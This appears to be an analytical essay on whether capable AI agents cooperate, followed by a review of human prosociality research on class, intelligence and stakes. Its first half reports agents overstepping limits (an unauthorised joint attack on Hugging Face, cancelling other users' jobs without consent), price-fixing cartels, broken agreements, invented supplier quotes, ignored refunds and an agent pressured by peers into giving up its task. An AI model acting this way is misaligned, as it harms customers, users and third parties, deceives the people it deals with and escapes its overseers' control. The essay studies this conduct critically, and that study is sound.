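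A count of outcomes doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of truce, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how well Mythos 5 served its users. A tournament that the users never approved partly resembles collusion, since the agents reach an agreement and outsiders bear some of the harm. The commentary recommends rules that agents cannot renegotiate, including narrower permissions, a duty to stop when orders conflict, and an independent check on whether the result is what the user wanted. Anthropic raises a similar concern that autonomy makes agents more useful but can weaken human oversight.

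### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Conflicts are usually milder than three incompatible orders. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied users whose requests compete for a limited resource but leave room for compromise. They compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everybody. The agents in the teams below could send each other messages or comments:

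| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share a queue before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients share a clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The last row shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

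The teams did worse in every case, and selfishness explains only part of it. With a shared computing budget, many agents did nothing at all. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, and the share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fell from 82% to 25%. (The larger teams also had different scenarios.)

The models differed in how they treated other users' work. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. This again suggests that developers' choices matter. However, Sonnet 5 also judged whether agents had consent, so the comparison would be more convincing with an independent judge. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent can help the group by cancelling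 a rival's unimportant job, even though this wrongs the rival's user.

In the clinic, the researchers gave every agent three extra instructions: insist on a same-day appointment, act on relevant information from any caller, and book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, so both teams overtook their coordinators. The instructions made about five times as much difference as the choice between the two models. This fits the third expectation, except that the instructions told the agents how to do the job and didn't ask them to care more about others.

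### Building software in groups of 10 to 80

Agents can also fail to work together when they share a goal. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository. To change the code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that someone then had to merge into the main version.

The games were all poor, but the models worked in different ways. The share of pull requests that were merged fell as the groups grew, steeply so for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned those changes. Such conflicts are much more likely in larger groups, since 10 agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160.

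Newer models merged most of their changes. Anthropic also measured how far each agent worked on the same files as others. If an agent wrote a share $p_f$ of file $f$, its code-sharing score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_f p_f\,(1-p_f)}{\sum_f p_f}.$$

An agent that works only on its own files scores 0. One that writes 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, and one that makes small contributions to many other agents' files scores close to 1.

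Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had low scores and avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models in this experiment, merged most of its changes while sharing files with other agents. Sonnet 5 had the best result even though it isn't at the top of Anthropic's range, in which Sonnet models are cheaper than Opus models of the same generation.

Hammond and colleagues expected agents with a common goal to get in each other's way less as they become more capable. These results support that expectation only in part, because dividing up the work avoids collisions without requiring much cooperation. Another of Anthropic's tests supports it better. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. About 85% of Mythos 5 groups voted for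 the right option, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the groups that chose wrongly did so because they didn't share or trust the decisive facts.

In the game project, Anthropic also tried assigning roles and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the chief executive had no real authority. That may not be why the appointment failed to help, because Paliskara and colleagues found in the shared-budget experiment that adding a team leader improved results at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. Their leaders had a clear aim, to get the most valuable work done by the end of the run, which is easier to pursue than making a good game.

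### When identical agents make the same choice

Copies of one model tend to act alike. When 30 agents started the game project at the same time, 18 gave their separate code branches the same name. When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

When agents tend to make the same decisions, the risk to the group changes even if each agent is as reliable as before. Suppose that each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a certain bad decision. If they decide independently, about three will make it, and the chance that all 30 do is practically zero. If they always decide alike, there is a 10% chance that all 30 make it.

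In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Their similarity gave them a reason to cooperate, but they did not act on it. Anthropic doesn't give the payoffs or the number of rounds, so the agents may have defected because they knew the game was about to end.

The job queue had a similar problem. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. An agent that sends requests more often has a better chance of getting its own job accepted, but if every agent does this, the requests overwhelm the system. The agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

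Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, and says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate. Communication can also help agents coordinate against outsiders, as when agents in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on minimum prices.

### Cooperation against the developer's wishes

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test worked together on an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), some agents justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing the same. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes a case, documented by the research organisation METR, in which agents persuaded another agent to give up its remaining time for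 an experiment that would help the group, even though this meant losing the chance to finish its own task.

These agents were capable, and they cooperated strongly even when one of them had to give up its own task. The incident doesn't show that capability made them cooperative, because OpenAI believes that training agents to work under other agents' direction played an important part. The sociologist Or Rubin, cited by i24NEWS, suggests that the agent that gave up its time may have yielded to pressure because it was trained to be agreeable, imitated the self-sacrifice in human writing, or learned from rewards for group success. These are only hypotheses, and none requires the agent to have cared about the others' welfare.

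Anderson sees a trade-off for developers. Training agents to defer to a group may make collusion more likely, while training them to resist other agents may make them stick to their own orders and fight, as the three programmers did. A higher cooperation rate is therefore not always better, because it also matters whom the agents cooperate with and whether the people they work for would approve.

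## Rival sellers: price agreements, broken promises and bargaining

When competing sellers cooperate, their customers usually pay more. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete to sell the same product, and those that could message each other privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In a vending-machine simulation in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 also coordinated prices with its rivals, but it broke 11 agreements with them. A capable seller may be better at setting up and policing a price agreement, but also at spotting when breaking one would be profitable.

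### When a price agreement holds

In Bertrand competition, sellers of identical goods set their prices at the same time and every customer buys from the cheapest. Suppose three sellers each pay $10 per unit, and in every round 24 customers each buy one unit at any price up to $15. If all three sellers charge $15, they split the customers and earn $40 each. A seller who charges $14.99 instead takes every customer and earns almost $120. The others then have the same reason to undercut $14.99, and so on until the price falls to about $10 and nobody earns much.

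The sellers face a social dilemma in which cooperating means keeping to $15 and defecting means undercutting that price. Defection benefits the customers, saving them up to $5 each.

Suppose the sellers meet repeatedly, agree on $15, and threaten to charge $10 forever if anyone undercuts. With n sellers and a total profit of Π per round, a seller who keeps to the agreement earns Π/n in every round. One who undercuts earns about Π once and nothing afterwards. The agreement holds if

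$$\frac{\Pi}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\Pi, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

The threshold for δ is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight. Each additional seller makes the agreement harder to sustain, because everyone's share shrinks while the reward for undercutting stays the same. If δ is the chance of another round, the game has to last at least n rounds on average for an agreement among n sellers to hold.

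This assumes that other sellers notice an undercut immediately. If they need two rounds to notice, the cheating seller collects the whole profit twice, and the thresholds rise to about 0.82 for three sellers and 0.94 for eight. Public prices therefore help sellers enforce an agreement, even though they also help customers find the cheapest offer.

### Price floors by the third round

In Anthropic's version of this game, all the agents paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market into niches. No price war had happened yet, so the agent had foreseen the danger. Under the first expectation, this kind of foresight produces cooperation, but here the cooperation would make customers pay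 higher prices.

When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it, because identical sellers who compete fiercely also charge the same price, at or just above the wholesale cost. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far above cost the matching prices were, which Anthropic doesn't say.

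If prices did stay high, closing the private channel removed the evidence of an agreement without helping customers. That would also be a problem for the law, because in the United States an explicit agreement between competitors to fix prices is a crime, whereas copying a rival's published price without one is generally legal.

Anthropic attributes the result partly to the agents' similarity, since competition can disappear when agents act alike. But similar agents can also all defect, as Anthropic's did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The pricing game can't show whether stronger models collude more, because Anthropic doesn't name the models or say how many times it ran the game.

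### Three models with vending machines

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, runs a longer and messier test that does compare named models. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and send money to each other.

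The July 2026 contest was between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but not which models they were, because they went by human names. The balances below come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The counts of broken agreements come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which draws on Andon Labs' post about the test.

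| Model | Final balance | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

In one case, the agreed minimum price was $2.15 and a seller charged $2.14. In the textbook model, the seller would win every customer by charging one cent less. At a real vending machine, it would probably win very few, so the formula above applies only loosely here.

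Opus 5 proposed price agreements and joined those that others proposed. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later it again suggested price floors and dividing up the products. It also invented quotes from competing suppliers to get lower wholesale prices.

Despite this, Opus 5 did not win the Arena contest. GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly ahead of it with far fewer broken agreements. TechRepublic connects Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 with the competitive test, but that figure is its solo average. Opus 5 was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Andon Labs' solo leaderboard, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619, although the margins of error (about $2,100 for Opus 5 and $1,300 for GPT-5.6 Sol) overlap.

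The count of 11 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many agreements each model made, which the published counts don't include. An agent that makes more agreements has more of them to break. If Opus 5 made 40 and Kimi K3 made two, Kimi would have been the less reliable partner. A broken price agreement harms the rivals who trusted it but may lower prices for customers, so it isn't obviously worse for the public than a kept one.

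### What the goal explains

According to TechRepublic, each model's mission was to make more money than the others. An agent that cares only about its lead over its rivals should undercut them, however patient it is. In the earlier example, the three sellers stay level whether they all keep to the $15 agreement or fight a price war from the start. A seller that undercuts the others gets almost $120 ahead of them in the first round, and it keeps that lead in the price war that follows. But for an agent that wants the highest balance for itself, a lasting agreement can be worth more than a single round of undercutting.

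The rules also did little to deter misconduct. The agents could report it to the management, but every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and no action followed. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty.

But all three models had the same goal and the same lack of enforcement by management, so these can't explain why they behaved differently. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. If the second figure also covers all six runs, refunds cost GPT-5.6 Sol about $109 per run, or 1.5% of its final balance. It paid even though it could have kept the money. This fits the third expectation, that an agent's disposition determines how it uses its ability.

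The simplest test would be to rerun the contest with one added sentence forbidding price coordination and false claims. TechRepublic cites a different benchmark, on how AI managers treat the agents under them, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Whether a similar instruction would stop price-fixing is unknown. If it did, that would suggest the conduct in July came more from a gap in the instructions than from a fixed trait of the model.

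### What awareness of a simulation explains

An agent that thinks it is playing a game may treat a broken promise as part of the play, like a bluff in poker, so its behavior may not show how it would act in a real business. Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, reports signs that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was in a game.

However, awareness of the simulation would explain the differences between models only if some models noticed it more often than others or were more influenced by it. Opus 5's remark about the Sherman Act also suggests that, at least at that moment, it thought the law might apply. Researchers could check whether awareness of the simulation matters by comparing an agent's conduct when its written reasoning mentions a simulation with its conduct when it doesn't. Even a clear difference would be only partly reassuring, because an agent that behaves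 badly whenever it suspects a test could mistake a real business for a test.

According to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be true, because a model that rarely deceives anyone in ordinary use might still do so in a year-long contest that rewards deception.

### Earlier and later models on the same test

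Andon Labs has tested other models in the same way, and their conduct varied a lot:

| Model | Price agreements | Treatment of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Recruited all three rivals into a cartel | Invented competing quotes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Joined cartels, but less than earlier Claude models | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | The only model in its contest to start collusion | Invented a competing quote |
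| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Proposed and joined agreements, and broke 11 | Invented competing quotes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 (September 2026) | None found | All three deceived suppliers |

Opus 4.6's cartel set prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. When its rivals agreed, the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else.

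The next few Claude models seem to support the idea that capability brings collusion. Opus 4.8 colluded less and earned less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes the lower earnings to weak negotiation, falling for scams and charging too much. Both the ambition and the misconduct returned with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model's plan to make a competitor dependent on it for stock and then dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

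The OpenAI models don't fit this pattern. In Sources' interview *What happens when AI runs a store*, Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, says that Claude models "love to do price cartels". GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won its contest by charging less. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 in the solo test, well above Opus 5's $11,182, and then won three of four Arena games without colluding. If the ability to run a business led to collusion, GPT-6 Sol should have colluded more than Opus 5.

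Larger Claude models were also the most cooperative in Affonso's games. The same disposition to cooperate with whoever else is playing may lead them to form cartels, where cooperation harms outsiders. That would explain the price agreements, but not why Opus 5 broke so many of them.

The September models did not collude, but they were still dishonest. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed on. An agent's conduct towards competitors is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat its suppliers.

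All these claims about behaviour rest on very few runs. The July contest had six, Fable 5's had five and the September contest had four. A model that colluded in a quarter of its games would have about a 32% chance of not colluding in any of four games. Each run contains thousands of messages, but later events in a run depend on earlier ones, so 11 broken agreements aren't 11 independent observations. The opponents also changed between contests. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude but didn't start any collusion in its contest with Fable 5, so it might not have colluded with different rivals.

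### Haggling over real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) partly avoids the worry about simulations, because the agents traded real goods for real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee had a budget of $100 and an agent that negotiated for them in a Slack channel, without human involvement until the deals were done. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

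Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and told participants only afterwards which was real. In two, including the real one, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the small Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The comparison between models therefore comes from these two markets, whose deals nobody carried out, although the goods and the owners' wishes were the same as in the real one.

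For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each. But the price estimates cover only items that sold, so they may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding keen buyers and sellers.

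A higher price doesn't mean that Opus was less cooperative. Suppose the bike's owner would have accepted anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. Any price in between makes both better off, and their combined gain is always $50:

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 | $8 | $42 | $50 |
| $65 | $35 | $15 | $50 |

Bargaining skill determines how the two sides divide the $50. It differs from a failure to cooperate, in which one side might refuse a fair price out of spite and the whole $50 would be lost. It also differs from deception, such as inventing a competitor's quote to get a better price. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, too, stronger negotiators took more from weaker partners while increasing the total gains. Project Deal doesn't show whether the total rose, because Haiku might otherwise have made some of Opus's extra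 deals.

The participants did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be due to chance.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. With only 28 people, the test could miss a real preference. The fairness scale may also hide differences. If one end means unfair to the buyer and the other unfair to the seller, Opus's advantages as a seller and as a buyer move the average in opposite directions and can cancel out. Still, people who see only their own deals have no simple way to know that a better agent would have got $65 for the bike.

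Instructions affected prices less than the choice of model did. Some participants told their agents to be friendly and others told them to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Aggressive buyers paid no less. Under the third expectation, a short instruction should matter more than a step up in capability, but the reverse was true here. However, these instructions concerned bargaining style, and prices depend on bargaining skill. An instruction about whether to lie, or whether to fix prices with other sellers, might matter much more.

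## Human helping: the effects of status, ability and stakes

Status, ability and incentives usually change together in AI agents, but psychologists and economists have sometimes separated them in people. In one Dutch city, wealthy households forwarded 81% of the letters that seemed to have been misdelivered to them, while poor households forwarded 38%. Players with higher scores on an intelligence test cooperated more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but only when the game was likely to continue for long enough. In Indian villages, people dividing a sum of money offered the other person a smaller share when the sum was much larger.

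### Do people with less give more?

*Having less, giving more* (Piff, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) reports four studies in which people of lower social class were more generous. They gave a stranger more points in a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. They also favoured donating a larger share of a salary to charity, handed over more in a trust game, and were more willing to spend time helping a lab partner who had arrived late. Social class usually means a combination of income, education and occupational prestige, although some studies ask people to rank themselves.

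The proposed explanation is that people with little money have to rely on others, so they pay more attention to others' needs and help more. Wealthier people can manage alone, so they have less reason to notice what others need.

The result became famous, but each of the four studies had only about 80 to 155 participants. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) also describes a statistical criticism of a related 2012 paper, in which Piff and other colleagues reported that higher-class people behaved less ethically in all seven studies. With samples that small, each study had about a 57% chance of finding the effect even if it was real, so the chance that all seven would find it was about 2%. This suggests that some unsuccessful results went unpublished.

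Direct replications of both papers have failed. FORRT's replication database lists a failed attempt to replicate *Having less, giving more* by Stamos and colleagues in 2020. They ran two large preregistered studies, one of which closely copied the dictator game with Californian students. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* repeated the 2012 paper's field studies, one of which had found that drivers of expensive cars broke traffic rules more often. It did not find the original effect either.

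### What the large surveys found

Korndörfer and colleagues used surveys with thousands of respondents and mostly found the opposite of the 2010 result. In both Germany and the United States, households one standard deviation higher in social class had roughly twice the odds of giving anything to charity. Higher-class people also volunteered more. In a trust game that 1,421 Germans played for real money, higher-class players sent more points to a stranger.

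Their analysis of donations also shows how earlier researchers could have reached the wrong conclusion by leaving out households that give nothing. Among American households that donate, the poorest give a larger share of their income than the richest (4.3% compared with 2.1%, by one estimate). But poor households are less likely to donate at all. If, for example, 20% of poor households and 60% of rich ones donated, poor households would give an average of 0.86% of their income (0.2 × 4.3%) and rich ones 1.26% (0.6 × 2.1%). When Korndörfer and colleagues included the households that gave nothing, the share of income donated rose with class in both countries.

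Some of the effects were small. In one survey, Americans reported how often they had done eight everyday favours, such as giving directions or carrying a stranger's bags. An increase of one standard deviation in class added 0.4 points to an average score of about 10. People who merely considered themselves higher class did not report more favours. Surveys also depend on honest answers, and wealthy people may feel more pressure to appear generous.

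*Social class and prosociality* (2025), the largest summary of this research, combined 471 studies with 2.3 million participants in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065, so class accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in prosocial behaviour. This correlation is too weak to predict much about how a particular rich or poor person will behave, but it is evidence against the claim that wealth generally makes people selfish.

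### Letters delivered to the wrong house

A rich person who gives away $10 may miss the money less than a poor person would. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, therefore looked for a favour that would be about as much trouble for the rich as for the poor. They or their helpers wore postal uniforms and delivered letters to the wrong homes in a medium-sized Dutch city. The recipients didn't know they were part of an experiment.

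Each envelope was partly transparent and held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, Joost, with a gift of €5 or €20. The gift was a banknote in half of the letters and a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use in the other half. Anyone who opened their post could forward the letter by dropping it in a public mailbox, which people estimated would take three minutes.

The 180 wealthy households had average wealth of about €2.5 million, and the 180 poor ones about €27,000. The table shows the share of letters each group returned.

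| Contents | Wealthy households | Poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |

The card is the better test of willingness to help, because keeping it gains the household nothing. Wealthy households still returned far more of the letters containing a card. Cash made a clear difference only for poor households, whose return rate was 20 percentage points lower when there was a banknote inside.

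Money worries explain part of the gap. The return rate of poor households fell by about 8 percentage points for each week since payday, while that of wealthy households hardly changed. After adjusting for payday and distance to a mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found that wealthy households were 31 percentage points more likely to return a card.

The researchers also checked several more mundane explanations. The post was not losing the letters, since 84 of 85 envelopes that the researchers posted themselves arrived. In a survey of tenants in social housing, 89% knew that they could return a letter through a mailbox. Poor households were also able to post a letter when they had a reason to. When the researchers offered €20 for posting an envelope, 60% of poor households and 69% of wealthy ones did it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

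This experiment is the strongest evidence against the 2010 finding, because it records what people did when they thought nobody was watching. But it tests one favour in one city, compares the extremes of wealth, and can't separate money from education or social standing. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* used lost letters in suburbs. It links the return rate to residents' education and occupation, and finds no consistent effect of their economic resources. If that is right, what people learn, or the kind of life that comes with a good job, may matter more than having money to spare.

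### Money, contact and an audience

The average effect of class is close to zero, so it is more useful to ask when the effect grows or changes direction. In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) argue that both sides of the debate are partly right, because poorer people feel more connected to others and so want to help someone in front of them, but can't always afford to.

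They tested this by reanalysing 245 of the studies in the 2025 summary. When people helped without meeting the recipient, for example by donating, the correlation between class and helping was 0.10. When they dealt with the recipient directly, it was 0.03. Higher-class people therefore lost most of their lead in face-to-face situations, but poorer people did not overtake them. The correlation was also higher when helping cost money, though by less. (That part is less secure, because the numbers of results given for costly and costless help don't add up.)

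Their evidence for the psychological explanation is weak. In a German survey, people of higher class felt less dependent on outside forces, and people who felt less dependent spent less time caring for others. The effect is statistically significant but amounts to about 11 seconds of care per working day.

Status may also affect giving time differently from giving money. Ellwood (2022), in *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money*, reports on a study in which higher-status people gave more money but less of their time. One possible reason is that highly paid people forgo more income for each hour they give. But this can't be a general rule, because Korndörfer and colleagues found that higher-class people volunteer more.

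In the 2025 summary, class was also more strongly correlated with helping when others could see the help (0.065) than when they couldn't (0.016). *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) suggests that higher-class people may care more about the reputation that public generosity brings, but adds that only a few studies addressed this. The Dutch letters don't fit this explanation, because the wealthy households returned far more of them even though nobody would have known if they had thrown them away.

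### Three reasons why status might change helping

Besides differing in social class, people can differ in their rank within a small group, or one can be better than a friend at a particular task. Psychologists have offered at least three accounts of how these differences in status affect helping, with different predictions.

According to Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), people help partly because it raises their status. In their experiments, members of a group could keep money or contribute it to the group. They contributed more when the others could see what they gave, and the most generous members gained the highest status and were the most preferred as partners. Giving raised status more when it cost the giver more. This account predicts that people will help most when others can see the help and it requires a large sacrifice.

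If generous people gain status, high-status people will be more generous on average even if having status changes nobody's behaviour. Researchers therefore have to assign status to measure its effect. Guinote and colleagues told students that their department had high or low prestige. As Korndörfer and colleagues recount, students in the low-prestige condition picked up more of the pens that an experimenter had dropped. These studies had only 44 to 82 participants, even fewer than the 2010 studies.

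Arie Nadler distinguishes between giving someone the answer to a problem and teaching them how to solve it. A person who is given only the answer will have to ask again next time, which keeps the helper in the stronger position. Nadler developed the idea mainly for relations between groups, and he expects a high-status group to prefer giving only the answer when it feels its position is threatened. If so, counting how often people help could be misleading, because a group that wants to keep others dependent might help often and still refuse to teach them the skills to manage alone.

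Abraham Tesser's account starts from the fact that people compare themselves with others. A friend's success can make a person proud, but it can also hurt if it is in something that matters to the person's own self-image. Both reactions should be stronger when the friend is closer.

Tesser and Smith tested this in 1980 with a word-guessing game. Students came with a friend and played alongside another pair of friends. Each student first tried to guess words from clues and heard that they had done rather poorly. They then chose clues for the others from a list that ranged from easy to hard, so they could secretly help or hinder them. The researchers told some students that the task measured important abilities and others that it was just a game.

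Students gave their friends easier clues than they gave strangers when the task was just a game, but harder clues when it supposedly measured something important. They weren't competing for a prize, so all they could protect by hindering a friend was their opinion of themselves. The study is small and old, so I would want to see a large replication before relying on the size of the effect.

Suppose a junior programmer asks a senior colleague for help with a bug. Hardy and Van Vugt's account predicts that the senior will be more willing to help in a team meeting than in a private message. Nadler's account suggests that the senior may fix the bug without explaining how, especially if the junior might soon take over the senior's job. In Tesser's account, help depends largely on how the senior sees themselves, so one who takes pride in being the team's best programmer may gladly help a beginner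 but hold back from helping a close colleague who is nearly as good. Comparing only how much high-status and low-status people help would not reveal any of these patterns.

### Intelligence and long games

Ability is more relevant than status to the question about AI agents. In experiments reported in 2019, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with others of similar intelligence. They first tested everyone on abstract patterns, then put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling them how they had been grouped.

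After each round, there was a 75% chance of another. Players with higher scores and those with lower scores began with similar cooperation rates. Over the session, the higher scorers came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation declined among the lower scorers. The gap grew gradually from small differences in how reliably players responded to a partner who had cooperated.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%. A game then lasts two rounds on average instead of four, so there is less to gain from a good relationship. The more intelligent players cooperated less in this version, which suggests that they cooperated when it was worth more to them, not simply because they were kinder.

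It also largely disappeared in two other repeated games, the stag hunt (which CoopEval also used) and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. Players in these games have no temptation to break a good arrangement for a quick gain. Intelligence made the biggest difference where players had to give up something now to avoid losing more later, as the first expectation about capable agents predicts.

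However, the experiment compares groups rather than individuals. When partners are reliable, cooperation earns more and everyone learns to do more of it. One intelligent player among people who often defect would have less reason to cooperate, so the results don't show that intelligent people are more cooperative in every group. Proto and colleagues also found that agreeable and conscientious people cooperated more at first, but the difference did not last.

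### Is generosity the first impulse?

Intelligence may help people cooperate in long games, but Rand, Greene and Nowak argued in 2012 that thinking harder makes people less generous in short ones. Li and Shirado based the title of their study of reasoning models on that of Rand and colleagues' paper, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. In a one-round public goods game with four players, people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and colleagues suggested that people make a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, and that they need time to notice that it doesn't in a one-round game.

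In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments under a common plan. The result depends on whom the analysis includes:

| Participants | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to a condition | 8.6 points more under time pressure | 0.4 points less |
| Only those who obeyed the time limit | 15.3 points more | 10.4 points more |

The apparent replication in the second row may reflect who was excluded. About 66% of the people under time pressure were left out because they failed to answer within ten seconds, compared with about 8% in the other condition who answered too early, so the result compares the fastest third of one group with almost all of the other. If people who decide quickly also tend to be generous, perhaps because they find the instructions easy or already know what they want to do, the time-pressure group will look more generous even if the time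 limit had no effect.

The first row avoids this problem because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact, and the effect disappears. But when most people miss the deadline, the time limit puts less pressure on the group than intended, so this comparison could miss a small real effect. Still, the replication gives no good reason to believe that a time limit makes people more generous. It also weakens the case that AI models which reason before choosing are repeating a well-established human pattern.

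### The dictator and ultimatum games with high stakes

Critics of these experiments often object that people can afford to be generous with a few dollars. Researchers usually test this by raising the stakes in the dictator and ultimatum games.

In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, the second player (the responder) can refuse the proposer's offer, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this should offer the smallest possible one.

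People don't play this way. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports that proposers offer about 40% on average and that responders often reject offers below 20%. A generous offer may come from kindness or from fear of rejection. In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the offer, and people usually give less, so part of the generosity in the ultimatum game must be strategic.

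Suppose that responders accept 10% offers half the time and 40% offers 95% of the time. A proposer who offers 10% keeps 0.5 × 90% = 45% of the money on average, and one who offers 40% keeps 0.95 × 60% = 57%. Even a selfish proposer should then offer 40%. But if responders become less willing to reject low offers when more money is involved, a selfish proposer should offer less.

Andersen and colleagues tested this in 2011 in villages in Northeast India, where wages were low enough for researchers to afford very large stakes. The 916 participants played with sums of 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. The smallest sum equalled about 1.6 hours of local wages, and the largest about 1,600 hours, or roughly 40 weeks of full-time work. The instructions encouraged low offers so that researchers would see enough of them to learn when people reject them.

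As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share of the money, though the amount in rupees was larger. Responders became less likely to reject a low share. Refusing a 10% offer cost a responder about ten minutes' wages at the lowest stake and 160 hours' wages at the highest, which is more than most people will give up to punish unfairness.

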